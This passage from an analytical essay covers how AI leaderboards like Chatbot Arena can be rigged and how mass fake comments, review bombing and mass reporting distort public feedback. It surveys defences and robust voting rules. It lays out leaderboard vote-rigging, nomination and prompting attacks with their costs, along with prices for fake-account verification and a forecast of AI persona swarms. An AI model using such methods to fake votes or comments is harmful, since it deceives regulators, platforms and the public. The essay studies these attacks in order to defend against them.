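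An attacker can avoid most of that effort by voting on every pair. If the target ranks just below another model, any vote against that model helps the target, whichever opponent the model faces. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted on every pair raised the target about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the pairs.

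Those results assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a harder test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify the models from their answers. The gain fell to about five places for an attacker with access to past votes, and to about three for one who could see only the public scores. Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred votes can improve a ranking, but the ten-place gain took far more.

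Both teams warned Arena in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of its data. As of January 2025, Arena knew of no real attempt to rig its rankings. That is mildly reassuring, though an attacker who spread votes over many accounts would be hard to notice.

### Leaderboard Hacking

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, looked for other ways to exploit the link with the Borda count. They used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, and added up to 10,000 votes or ten models at a time:

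| Method | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Casts whichever vote helps the target most on each pair | 20 places |
| Simplified strategic voting | Votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the worse answer | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters ten copies of a model that helps the target, like C in the example | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions in a language that suits the target | 15 places |
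| Nomination and prompting together | Enters the copies, then asks the questions | 45 places |

These figures are for whichever model gained most. Strategic voting raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. The best gain from nomination averaged only 2.7 places per model. The combined attack raised only nine models by more than ten places, so the 45-place jump is an extreme case. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

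The models that were easiest to move up the rankings by voting or nomination tended to be just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, so a small increase in score could move them past several others. Models near the top of Arena are in a similar position.

Strategic prompting is unusual because every vote can be honest, so a check for dishonest votes wouldn't detect it. The attacker only needs to know which kinds of questions the target model answers well, and doesn't have to recognise the models. For example, one model from the company Reka rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added votes on questions in Hungarian.

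The simulation probably exaggerates the gains from this attack. It added copies of existing votes and considered any language with at least 20 votes. A model that won most of 20 Hungarian votes may have been lucky. Copying those votes repeats the luck, while a real attacker would get new results. Gains did tend to be larger when the chosen language had fewer votes. But Fleisig and colleagues also found gains of up to 14 places when they sorted questions by broad traits such as creativity or mathematics, where luck should matter less.

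Nomination would be hard in practice because a leaderboard would probably notice ten near-identical entries. But the underlying weakness affects rankings even without an attack. When the researchers removed one family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, some of the remaining models changed order relative to each other, by up to four ranks. Having fewer votes explained only part of this. The order of two models therefore depends partly on which other models the leaderboard lists.

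### What it would take on the main leaderboard

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues tested their attacks on a dataset of votes rather than a live leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as their dataset. When they varied the size of the dataset from a quarter to twice the original, the number of votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, an attack that took 2,000 votes on their dataset would take 100,000 on the main leaderboard, and one that took 10,000 would take 500,000.

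Extrapolating that far is risky, but the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggests something similar. Their 206,000 questions equal about 12% of the votes in their dataset. Moving a model many places on a large leaderboard would therefore take a lot of work, but a company with money and a strong motive could do it. Arena's coding and search leaderboards are much more vulnerable to rigging because they are only about the size of the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used.

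### Private tests and the best of many scores

A company can also raise its ranking without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under anonymous labels and publish only the best one's score. Over three months shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions, and Google tested 10 in the same period. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

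Picking the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. After 3,000 votes in close contests, a model's score has a typical random error of about 6 points. If a company tested 27 identical models, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average, enough to raise a model about four places near the top of the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, but a company that could keep the higher score would still have gained four places by chance.

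The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about their simulated gain, giving it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is a much more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone.

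Companies usually test models that differ, though. Private testing then shows a company which version visitors like best, and that version keeps its advantage as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best model. But the version that wins votes may not serve users best, for the same reasons that thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery.

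Another problem is that a company can enter a different model from the one it releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was, in Arena's words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It differed from the version people could download, so visitors voted on a model that most of them couldn't use. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized.

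### Unequal access to data

Companies also learn from the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, because Arena showed their models more often and kept more of them on the site. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience.

Arena also disputed a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. The later version of the paper reports that 8.9% went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to other models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%.

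To measure how much Arena's data helped, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that uses questions from the site, but made little difference on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result can't show how far a model would rise in a ranking based on human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that a company can train for Arena's kind of question without improving its model much elsewhere.

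### Entering copies of your own model

A company can benefit from the same kind of luck without private testing by openly entering several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Each copy receives different votes, so each is another chance to get lucky. Hays and colleagues proved that this can work even if all voters share the same tastes, so it is a separate problem from the Borda count.

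Suppose ten companies each enter one model, and the models are equally good. Each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead of one, there are 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

Hays and colleagues also simulated adding copies of models, using Arena scores from 1 January 2026. Some models rose seven places or more with one extra copy, and more copies brought further gains. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding. The advantage depends on luck, so it would disappear with unlimited votes.

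### Making rigged votes expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues doubt that any leaderboard can stop a determined attacker with enough money, who could simply hire people to vote. They aim to raise the price instead. If each account may ask 100 questions, the attack that took 206,000 questions needs 2,060 accounts, and requiring a login makes each account harder to obtain. (Proving that every account belongs to a different person is harder still.)

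Another option is to ignore votes on questions that someone has already used. The attacker would then have to prepare the recognition program for each new question, at about $2.20 per question, which would add roughly $450,000 to the cost of the same attack. This defense would do little against a company promoting its own model, because the company could hide a signal in the model's answers or check them against its own records.

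Leaderboards can also look for unusual voters. An attacker who votes at random on pairs without the target model is easy to detect, but one who follows the public ranking on those pairs looks normal. A leaderboard could publish slightly wrong scores to catch people who copy them, but this would also mislead everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time could cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the attack's gain.

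They also tried discarding results in which a model beat an opponent that had been at least 70% likely to win. Their attack still raised a model by at least six places. The filter is also unfair to weaker models, since it throws away their honest wins and makes the favourite appear unbeatable.

Strategic prompting needs a different remedy. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight, so that 10,000 extra questions in Hungarian can't outweigh the rest. But someone would have to choose the groups, and equal weights would give a rare language as much influence as a common one.

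### Changing how the votes count

The most developed defence against helpful rivals is to give less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In a harmonic Borda count, first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. Fleisig and colleagues adapted this to Bradley-Terry by ranking the models on their head-to-head results, then weighting each win by

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

where r is the winner's rank and β sets the strength of the adjustment. At β = 0 all wins count equally. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth-ranked model as 0.325.

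| β | Largest gain from nomination | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places |

The researchers prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the original ranking less. Full weighting makes models considerably easier to promote on average.

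Real elections offer some encouraging evidence for harmonic weighting. Voters and candidates in Kiribati have exploited a classic Borda count, but similar tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses a harmonic version. However, the weighting favours models that are already near the top, and Fleisig and colleagues haven't tested it against strategic voting or prompting. Changing the formula probably won't remove every opportunity for manipulation, since almost any voting rule leaves some room for strategy.

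### Limiting the benefit of luck

To deal with copies, Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. A model's score would be capped at the lowest score among the models its maker ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If they score 1,450 and 1,465, the second drops to 1,450, and the company gains nothing from the lucky score. This method doesn't require identifying which models are copies.

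This does some harm to honest companies that misjudge their own models, because a weaker model can hold down a better one that its maker ranked below it. One version of the method avoids most of that harm by ignoring the company's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models. The method wouldn't stop strategic nomination, since a rival like C can help without a high score.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena chose a milder rule. It at first planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies the label to any model that was tested anonymously, until it has "enough" new votes. Companies may still test many versions privately,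 but Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and requires a model with an early public score to match the model its maker releases.

A label helps only readers who notice it. Hays and colleagues point out that Arena could completely remove the luck from private testing by leaving out votes collected before release. The ranking would then take longer to settle, and companies would still learn which version visitors prefer.

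Leaderboards could also give closely matched models the same rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks with fixed questions and found that in 12 of them, several models belonged in the top group once the analysis allowed for chance. Arena's closely matched scores would probably produce similar groups. A three-point gain would then usually not improve a model's rank, though companies with models near the edge of a group would still have a reason to cheat.

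## Fake accounts, mass reporting and organised comment campaigns

Regulators, moderators and app stores also act on public feedback, and people have flooded all of them with organised or fake responses. A flood is easy to notice, but it may be hard to tell what caused it. Suppose an app that normally gets 100 reviews a day receives 50,000 one-star reviews overnight. The company may have angered 50,000 customers, an organiser may have asked a large following to leave bad reviews, or one person may control 50,000 accounts.

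Only the person with 50,000 accounts is plainly committing fraud, because the reviews misstate how many people object. Customers who react to the same event are giving ordinary feedback, even if it all arrives at once.

Brigading is harder to judge, because sincere participants are acting much like people who sign a petition. Their number mostly reflects the organiser's reach, so it's a poor measure of general opinion, but nobody has lied. Participants do act dishonestly if they review a product they have never used or report a post they know breaks no rule. Sending comments under real people's names without their permission is a kind of Sybil attack.

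### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

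Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and a source that investigators couldn't identify submitted another 1.6 million, bringing the total against to more than 9.3 million. The raw count therefore couldn't be used even to tell which side had more support.

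The industry campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more later paid $615,000. Together these penalties exceeded the campaign's budget, but the group that funded the campaign was not party to any of the settlements.

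Security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) argued that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and warned that AI was making it possible to mass-produce comments that seem genuine.

### The Southern California air-quality rule

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most of its agenda items attract only a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

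It isn't clear that AI wrote the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages.

The evidence of false names is also incomplete. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Because the other 167 didn't reply, the share of the 172 who had nothing to do with their letters could be from 2% to 99%. There were other warning signs. Messages that appeared to come from different people came from a single CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. But Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 emails would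 be a response rate of about 4%, which a genuine campaign might achieve.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. That influence could have changed the outcome, because the rules would have passed if two members had switched sides. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

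A much smaller campaign may have been enough to influence regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 letters opposing a local rule on gas water heaters. Regulators noted the opposition, and their staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Ten people whose names appeared on letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't sent them.

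### Review bombing and mass reporting

Review bombing is a sudden wave of bad reviews, usually over something a company has done. In January 2021 the share-trading app Robinhood stopped its customers from buying shares in GameStop while the price was soaring. Angry users drove the app's rating on Google's app store down to about one star. Google deleted roughly 100,000 reviews, which brought the rating back to about four stars. It told The Verge that it had removed only reviews that it was confident had broken its rules against manipulating ratings. More bad reviews soon pulled the rating down again, and Google reportedly left them up.

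Many of the reviewers were customers with a serious complaint, and others were probably responding to appeals on Reddit. Google could see that the reviews arrived together, but it couldn't tell the two groups apart from timing alone. Deleting the reviews risked hiding users' most important feedback on the app that week.

In mass reporting, people file large numbers of complaints to get a post or an account removed. Meta's threat report of December 2021 described a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds of false reports against some targets and thousands against others. They also set up fake accounts in their targets' names, then reported the real accounts as impostors. Most of the accounts they reported from were real or duplicates, so a ban on invented identities would not have stopped them.

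Mass reporting can get an innocent post removed even if moderators judge each report on its merits. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes an innocent post 1% of the time, and each report is reviewed separately by a different moderator. After 100 reports, the chance that at least one moderator removes the post is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A site can avoid this by merging all reports of a post into one review. It can still use the number of reports to decide how soon to review the post, which helps when a post is dangerous.

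### What 10,000 false votes cost

Many sites require a new user to enter a code sent by text message to a phone number. Vendors get around this check with banks of SIM cards that receive the codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in Science, introduced an index of what they charge in 197 countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. If each account may vote once, 10,000 votes would cost:

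| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with numbers from another. If the buyer has to pay for failures, 10,000 working accounts at the US price would cost about $12,400 from the first vendor and $2,900 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, because sites now block many of the cheap virtual ones.

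An attacker can usually register accounts in whichever country is cheapest, because an account registered in one country can post about another's elections on Facebook without most people noticing. But WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so an attacker on those apps needs local numbers. Average prices are about $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, and they rose by 15% and 12% respectively in the month before national elections.

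Renting existing accounts is far cheaper than creating them, presumably because sellers use the same accounts for many customers. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 buys 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so 10,000 comments would cost €500. For the leaderboard attacks, verifying the 2,060 new accounts needed to ask 206,000 questions would cost about $540 at the US price.

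Sometimes false votes take almost no effort. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments on proposed rules, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities the file represented. It accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that actually had about 164,000. The government has removed the question but hasn't corrected the old totals.

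### What researchers expect of AI personas

The prices above don't include the work of making the accounts look like different people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do much of that work. They describe one operator running thousands of personas, each with its own memory and writing style. The personas could join real communities, pursue a shared goal in different words, and change tactics based on how people react. They could also like each other's posts to make an opinion look popular.

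This is largely a forecast, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They argue that AI could overcome the limits of cost and speed that constrain human-run operations. AI seems likely to increase the volume and variety of messages, but they wouldn't necessarily persuade many more people.

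Fake commenters only have to convince an agency or a company that they are real, which is much easier than persuading the public. Some operators have already begun to use AI for this on a small scale. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used it to hold automated conversations.

### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it hinders | Main cost or gap |
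|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age, limits on activity | Bursts from newly created accounts | Silences new users; attackers can wait or rent old accounts |
| Phone check | Unlimited free accounts | Costs attackers cents in many countries; excludes people without their own number |
| Identity document | Most invented people | Puts sensitive data at risk; excludes people without documents |
| Proof of personhood | One person posing as many | Needs a trusted issuer; people can sell their credentials |
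| Detecting synchronised behaviour | Accounts that act alike | Can punish genuine campaigns |
| Merging duplicate comments | Copied letters | Misses reworded letters |
| Priority for trusted flaggers | Delays caused by floods of bad reports | Gives approved organisations more influence |
| Suspending abusive reporters | Repeated false reports by one account | Misses people who each file one |

Detecting synchronised behaviour means looking for accounts whose actions match too closely to be independent. Suppose two accounts each review 20 of the 10,000 apps in a store. If they choose at random, they should have 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, apps in common on average. An overlap of 15 is almost certainly not chance, but it doesn't by itself show that one person controls both accounts, because the owners may be friends or members of the same forum. Operators can also make their accounts harder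 to link by giving each persona different habits. Schroeder and colleagues expect some to train their personas to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements, so they see detection as a way to raise an attacker's costs.

Merging duplicates works well on form letters. The US Environmental Protection Agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so it can read each argument once. For a 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects, it had received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, including 47 that each represented a mass campaign. AI makes merging less useful because it can word the same argument in 20,000 ways. A program that groups letters by meaning could catch many of these, but it might also merge a letter containing an important new fact with the rest.

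Any of these methods might have missed the lead generators in 2017 if they had varied their text. Checking that each name matched a real address wouldn't have helped, since many of the names and addresses were real. The FCC could have emailed the supposed senders and counted only the comments they confirmed, but this would have worked only if the campaign hadn't also supplied false email addresses.

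### Proving that someone is a person

Proof of personhood aims to show that an account belongs to one real human without revealing who they are. An issuer checks that someone is a distinct person, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an eye, and gives them a digital credential. When they vote on a site, the credential produces a code that is the same every time they use that site but different on every other site. The site can reject a second vote with the same code. In a well-designed system, the site's operators never learn the voter's name, and two sites can't compare codes to track the same person.

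Requiring proof of personhood would make a Sybil attack much more expensive, because the attacker would need 10,000 people instead of 10,000 phone numbers. The attacker could still pay people to lend out their credentials, and at $5 each, 10,000 votes would cost $50,000. Proof of personhood also has no effect on brigading, because the participants are already real people.

Schroeder and colleagues support stronger checks but say that proof of humanity is "no panacea". Millions of people online lack identification, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and a database of faces or eye scans is a serious privacy risk. Rules that require real names can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. People like the Vietnamese activists in Meta's report might stop posting if they had to show a passport.

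An identity check that drives away real voters can distort a result more than the fraud it prevents. Suppose 10,000 real people vote on a rule, 4,000 for it and 6,000 against, and someone adds 1,000 fake votes in favour. Reported support rises from 40% to 45%. The organiser then introduces an identity check that stops all the fake votes but also drives away 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents, who have more to fear from being identified. That leaves 3,600 votes on each side, so reported support rises to 50%.

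Fees raise similar problems. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes an Irish public body that now takes appeals only by web form or post, after staff complained about long, error-filled submissions written with AI. The web form has a word limit, and staff worried about people who find it hard to use. Each appeal already costs €50, so 10,000 false appeals would cost €500,000, far more than the same number of fake accounts usually would. But €50 can also deter someone who has a good case but little money.

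California has instead tried to ban the deception, with a law that forbids people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on proposals or request public records. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would.

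Supporters relied heavily on the Southern California case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), quotes local governments claiming that "many" of the supposed senders knew nothing of their emails, although the agency had confirmed only three. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban on AI impersonation wouldn't have covered that campaign. It also wouldn't cover someone who copied names from a stolen list and pasted in a form letter, as happened in 2017, though other laws might.

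The bill's opponents, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, asked how an official would know that a comment came from AI. They feared that agencies could dismiss a real person as a machine, or would have to question commenters, who can legally use an alias at many public meetings in California. The committee's amendments protected people's own use of AI, including use by disabled people, but didn't settle how officials should distinguish a person's comment from an AI's.

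### Trusted flaggers and abusive notices in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with false reports by giving priority to approved senders. National regulators can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has expertise in spotting illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. Platforms must handle its notices before others, though they don't have to agree with them. If it sends many inaccurate notices, the platform must tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status. The priority system keeps a flood of bad reports from delaying urgent ones. It also gives more influence to organisations that a public authority has approved, which worries some defenders of free speech.

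After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop handling notices from anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded ones. They must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of the total these made up, how serious they were, and the person's intentions, if identifiable. That should work against one account that files 1,000 false reports, but not against 1,000 accounts that file one each. The rule covers notices of illegal content, so a false report that a post breaks the site's own rules may fall outside it. Small companies are mostly exempt.

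When someone loses a post or an account, the platform must explain its decision and consider an appeal, and it can't leave the appeal entirely to software. This may help a person whom a group has falsely reported more than the penalties for the group, but a successful appeal can come too late for an activist who loses an account on the day of a protest.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

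One reply to these worries is that making regulations isn't a vote. US law requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). According to Marcum and Paine's *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. So 100,000 letters complaining that heat pumps are expensive contain one argument, and a plumber's letter with actual installation costs may be more useful than all of them. An agency that followed this principle strictly would have no reason to care whether an argument came from one person or 10,000.

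This is a good reason not to decide a rule by counting comments, but agencies and politicians notice how many they receive. The members of the Southern California board were elected officials or appointees, and they could have assumed that 20,000 angry emails came from 20,000 voters.

The number of people who hold a view can also be relevant. If a rule depends on people's cooperation, it matters whether a few households or half a city would resist it. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, has published an argument that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. Free Press, which campaigns for net neutrality, objects to treating organised comments from real people like fraudulent ones. The distinction matters because most people lack the time or expertise to write a technical comment, and signing a prepared letter may be the only way they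 will take part.

A mass comment campaign takes up officials' time even if they ignore the number of comments. If an official spends two minutes on each of 20,000 differently worded letters, reading them takes about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. AI can also invent plausible evidence, which takes much longer than two minutes to check.

An agency that wants to know how many people hold a view can survey a random sample of residents, which a campaign can't flood. It can read the comments for arguments and evidence. The Southern California board would have learned more about local opinion from a modest survey, even with some refusals, than it did from the 20,000 emails.

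## Aggregation rules that limit the power of a small group

Account checks keep out some dishonest votes, but others will get through. The damage they do then depends on the aggregation rule.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose 100 accounts score a chatbot from 0 to 10. Ninety honest users give it 7, and ten colluders give it 0. The colluders lower the mean from 7 to 6.3, but the median, the middle score when all are sorted, stays at 7. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Discarding 10% at each end removes all ten zeros and ten of the sevens, so the trimmed mean is also 7.

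The trimmed mean fully protects only against groups no larger than the share it discards. With 15 colluders and 85 honest users, five zeros would remain and lower the result to about 6.6. The median can withstand a much larger group when honest users agree. In this example, 49 colluders out of 100 couldn't move it.

The median does badly when opinion is divided. Suppose 52 people give the chatbot 9 and 48 give it 1, and then five more accounts give it 1:

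| | Before | After five more scores of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Trimmed mean (10% at each end) | 5.20 | 4.95 |
| Median | 9 | 1 |

Fewer than 5% of voters can move the median across most of the scale when the rest are split almost evenly between high and low scores, with nobody in between. Thumbs ratings always have this problem because they allow only two scores. Their median is the majority verdict, so 51% approval gives the same result as 99%.

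The trimmed mean handles both examples, but like the median it can't distinguish colluders from an honest minority. Suppose 92 of 100 users rate a chatbot 8 and the other eight rate it 0 because it gave them dangerous medical advice. The median and the trimmed mean are both 8, the same as if those eight people had never voted. A company that uses either rule needs another way to learn about rare but serious harm.

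### Limiting how far each person can move the result

Trimming and medians also need enough honest votes to work. On a site with millions of videos, many have few honest scores or none. If only one account has scored a video, that account's score is both the mean and the median.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a stricter standard. Adding or removing any one voter should change an item's score by at most a fixed amount, L, however few other people have voted. They prove that the mean and the median both fail this test, and offer a modified median that passes it. The modified rule chooses the score z that makes this total as small as possible:

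z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ|

Each θ is one voter's score, and the sum covers everyone who scored the item. Scores are distances above or below a neutral point, which counts as 0. Without its first term, the formula would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result back towards neutral, and it pulls harder as the result moves further away. The two forces balance when

z = L × (votes above z − votes below z)

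unless z reaches a score that voters actually gave, where it can stop sooner.

With the neutral point at 5 on the 0-to-10 scale and L set to 0.1, an account that gives 10 to an otherwise unrated video lifts its score only to 5.1. The chatbot with 90 honest users and ten colluders still scores 7. In the divided population, the score starts at 5 + 0.1 × (52 − 48) = 5.4, and the five extra votes lower it to 4.9. A group of F colluders can move a score by at most F × L, which is 0.5 for those five votes.

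The rule restricts honest voters just as much. If ten people honestly give a video a 7 and nobody else votes, its score is 6, and it takes 20 such votes to reach 7. Reducing L to 0.01 would limit ten colluders to shifting the score by 0.1, but it would then take 200 honest votes to reach 7. The number of votes needed is proportional to 1/L.

That drawback may be acceptable for recommending videos, where a site loses little by waiting before it promotes something obscure. The same rule would be a poor choice for handling reports of dangerous advice, because the first few reports matter most.

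The limit also applies to each account rather than each person. With L at 0.1, one person with 50 accounts could raise an unrated video's score from 5 to 10. Verifying those accounts by phone would cost about $13 at US prices.

### Voters who use the scale differently

Reviewers use rating scales differently. One may score everything between 6 and 8, while another uses the whole scale. When an item has only a few reviewers, its score can depend on which kind of reviewer it happened to get.

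Allouah and colleagues try to correct for this with their full method, Mehestan. It rescales each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then compares pairs of voters on the items both have scored, and uses the comparisons to put everyone's scores on a common scale. Finally, it applies the modified median to each item. Each step limits any one voter's influence to L/7, so that the combined effect stays within L.

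The researchers prove that Mehestan recovers the voters' shared preferences if everyone agrees apart from their use of the scale, every two voters have some items in common that both scored differently, and enough people have scored each item. A sufficient number is

(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

where the gaps are differences between the items' true scores. For four videos with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L at 0.1, the formula asks for 80 × 16, or 1,280, voters per video. Few videos would ever get that many.

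Mehestan can work with far fewer voters. In a simulation with 150 voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 on each voter's influence made the results more resistant to malicious voters and reduced accuracy only slightly when there were none. But when votes were scarcest, a simpler method that rescaled each voter's scores separately and took the median did better, because too few voters had scored the same items for Mehestan to compare their scores.

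The simulation also favored the method. Honest voters disagreed only in how they used the scale, whereas real voters also have different tastes. The attackers all submitted the same random scores, but a real attacker would probably concentrate on a few items. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no rule with a fixed limit on each person's influence can always recover a view held by a majority rather than by everyone.

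### Tournesol

The video-recommendation project Tournesol puts these ideas into practice. Contributors compare two YouTube videos at a time by moving a slider for each of several criteria, such as reliability. *Tournesol* (2021) describes how the software turns these comparisons into a personal score for each contributor and video, then combines the personal scores into an overall one. The project later adapted Mehestan for this purpose. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, one of the researchers behind Mehestan, belongs to the association that runs Tournesol. Tournesol also bases people's voting rights partly on their email domain and partly on whether other contributors trust them, which makes fake accounts less useful.

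Tournesol is small; the Firefox version of its browser extension had about 1,700 users in May 2026. With so few people and so many videos on YouTube, it has the shortage of votes that Mehestan is meant to handle. But it probably hasn't faced the well-funded attacks that a larger site would attract.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Real people with one account each may also misreport their views. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot deserves 7, but its mean score is 5. Giving it 10 brings the mean closer to 7 than an honest score would. Exaggerating doesn't help under the median, because a 7 and a 10 both count as one vote above the middle. It can help under a trimmed mean, because the rule may discard the 10 instead of another high score, which then counts toward the mean.

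A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their view, whatever everyone else does. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the only strategyproof rules that pick one winner without using chance are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. The theorem applies when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order.

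For example, suppose a company asks 100 people how its chatbot should treat medical questions:

- 45 want it to refuse them.
- 15 want it to answer with a warning, and would rather have free answers than refusals.
- 40 want it to answer freely.

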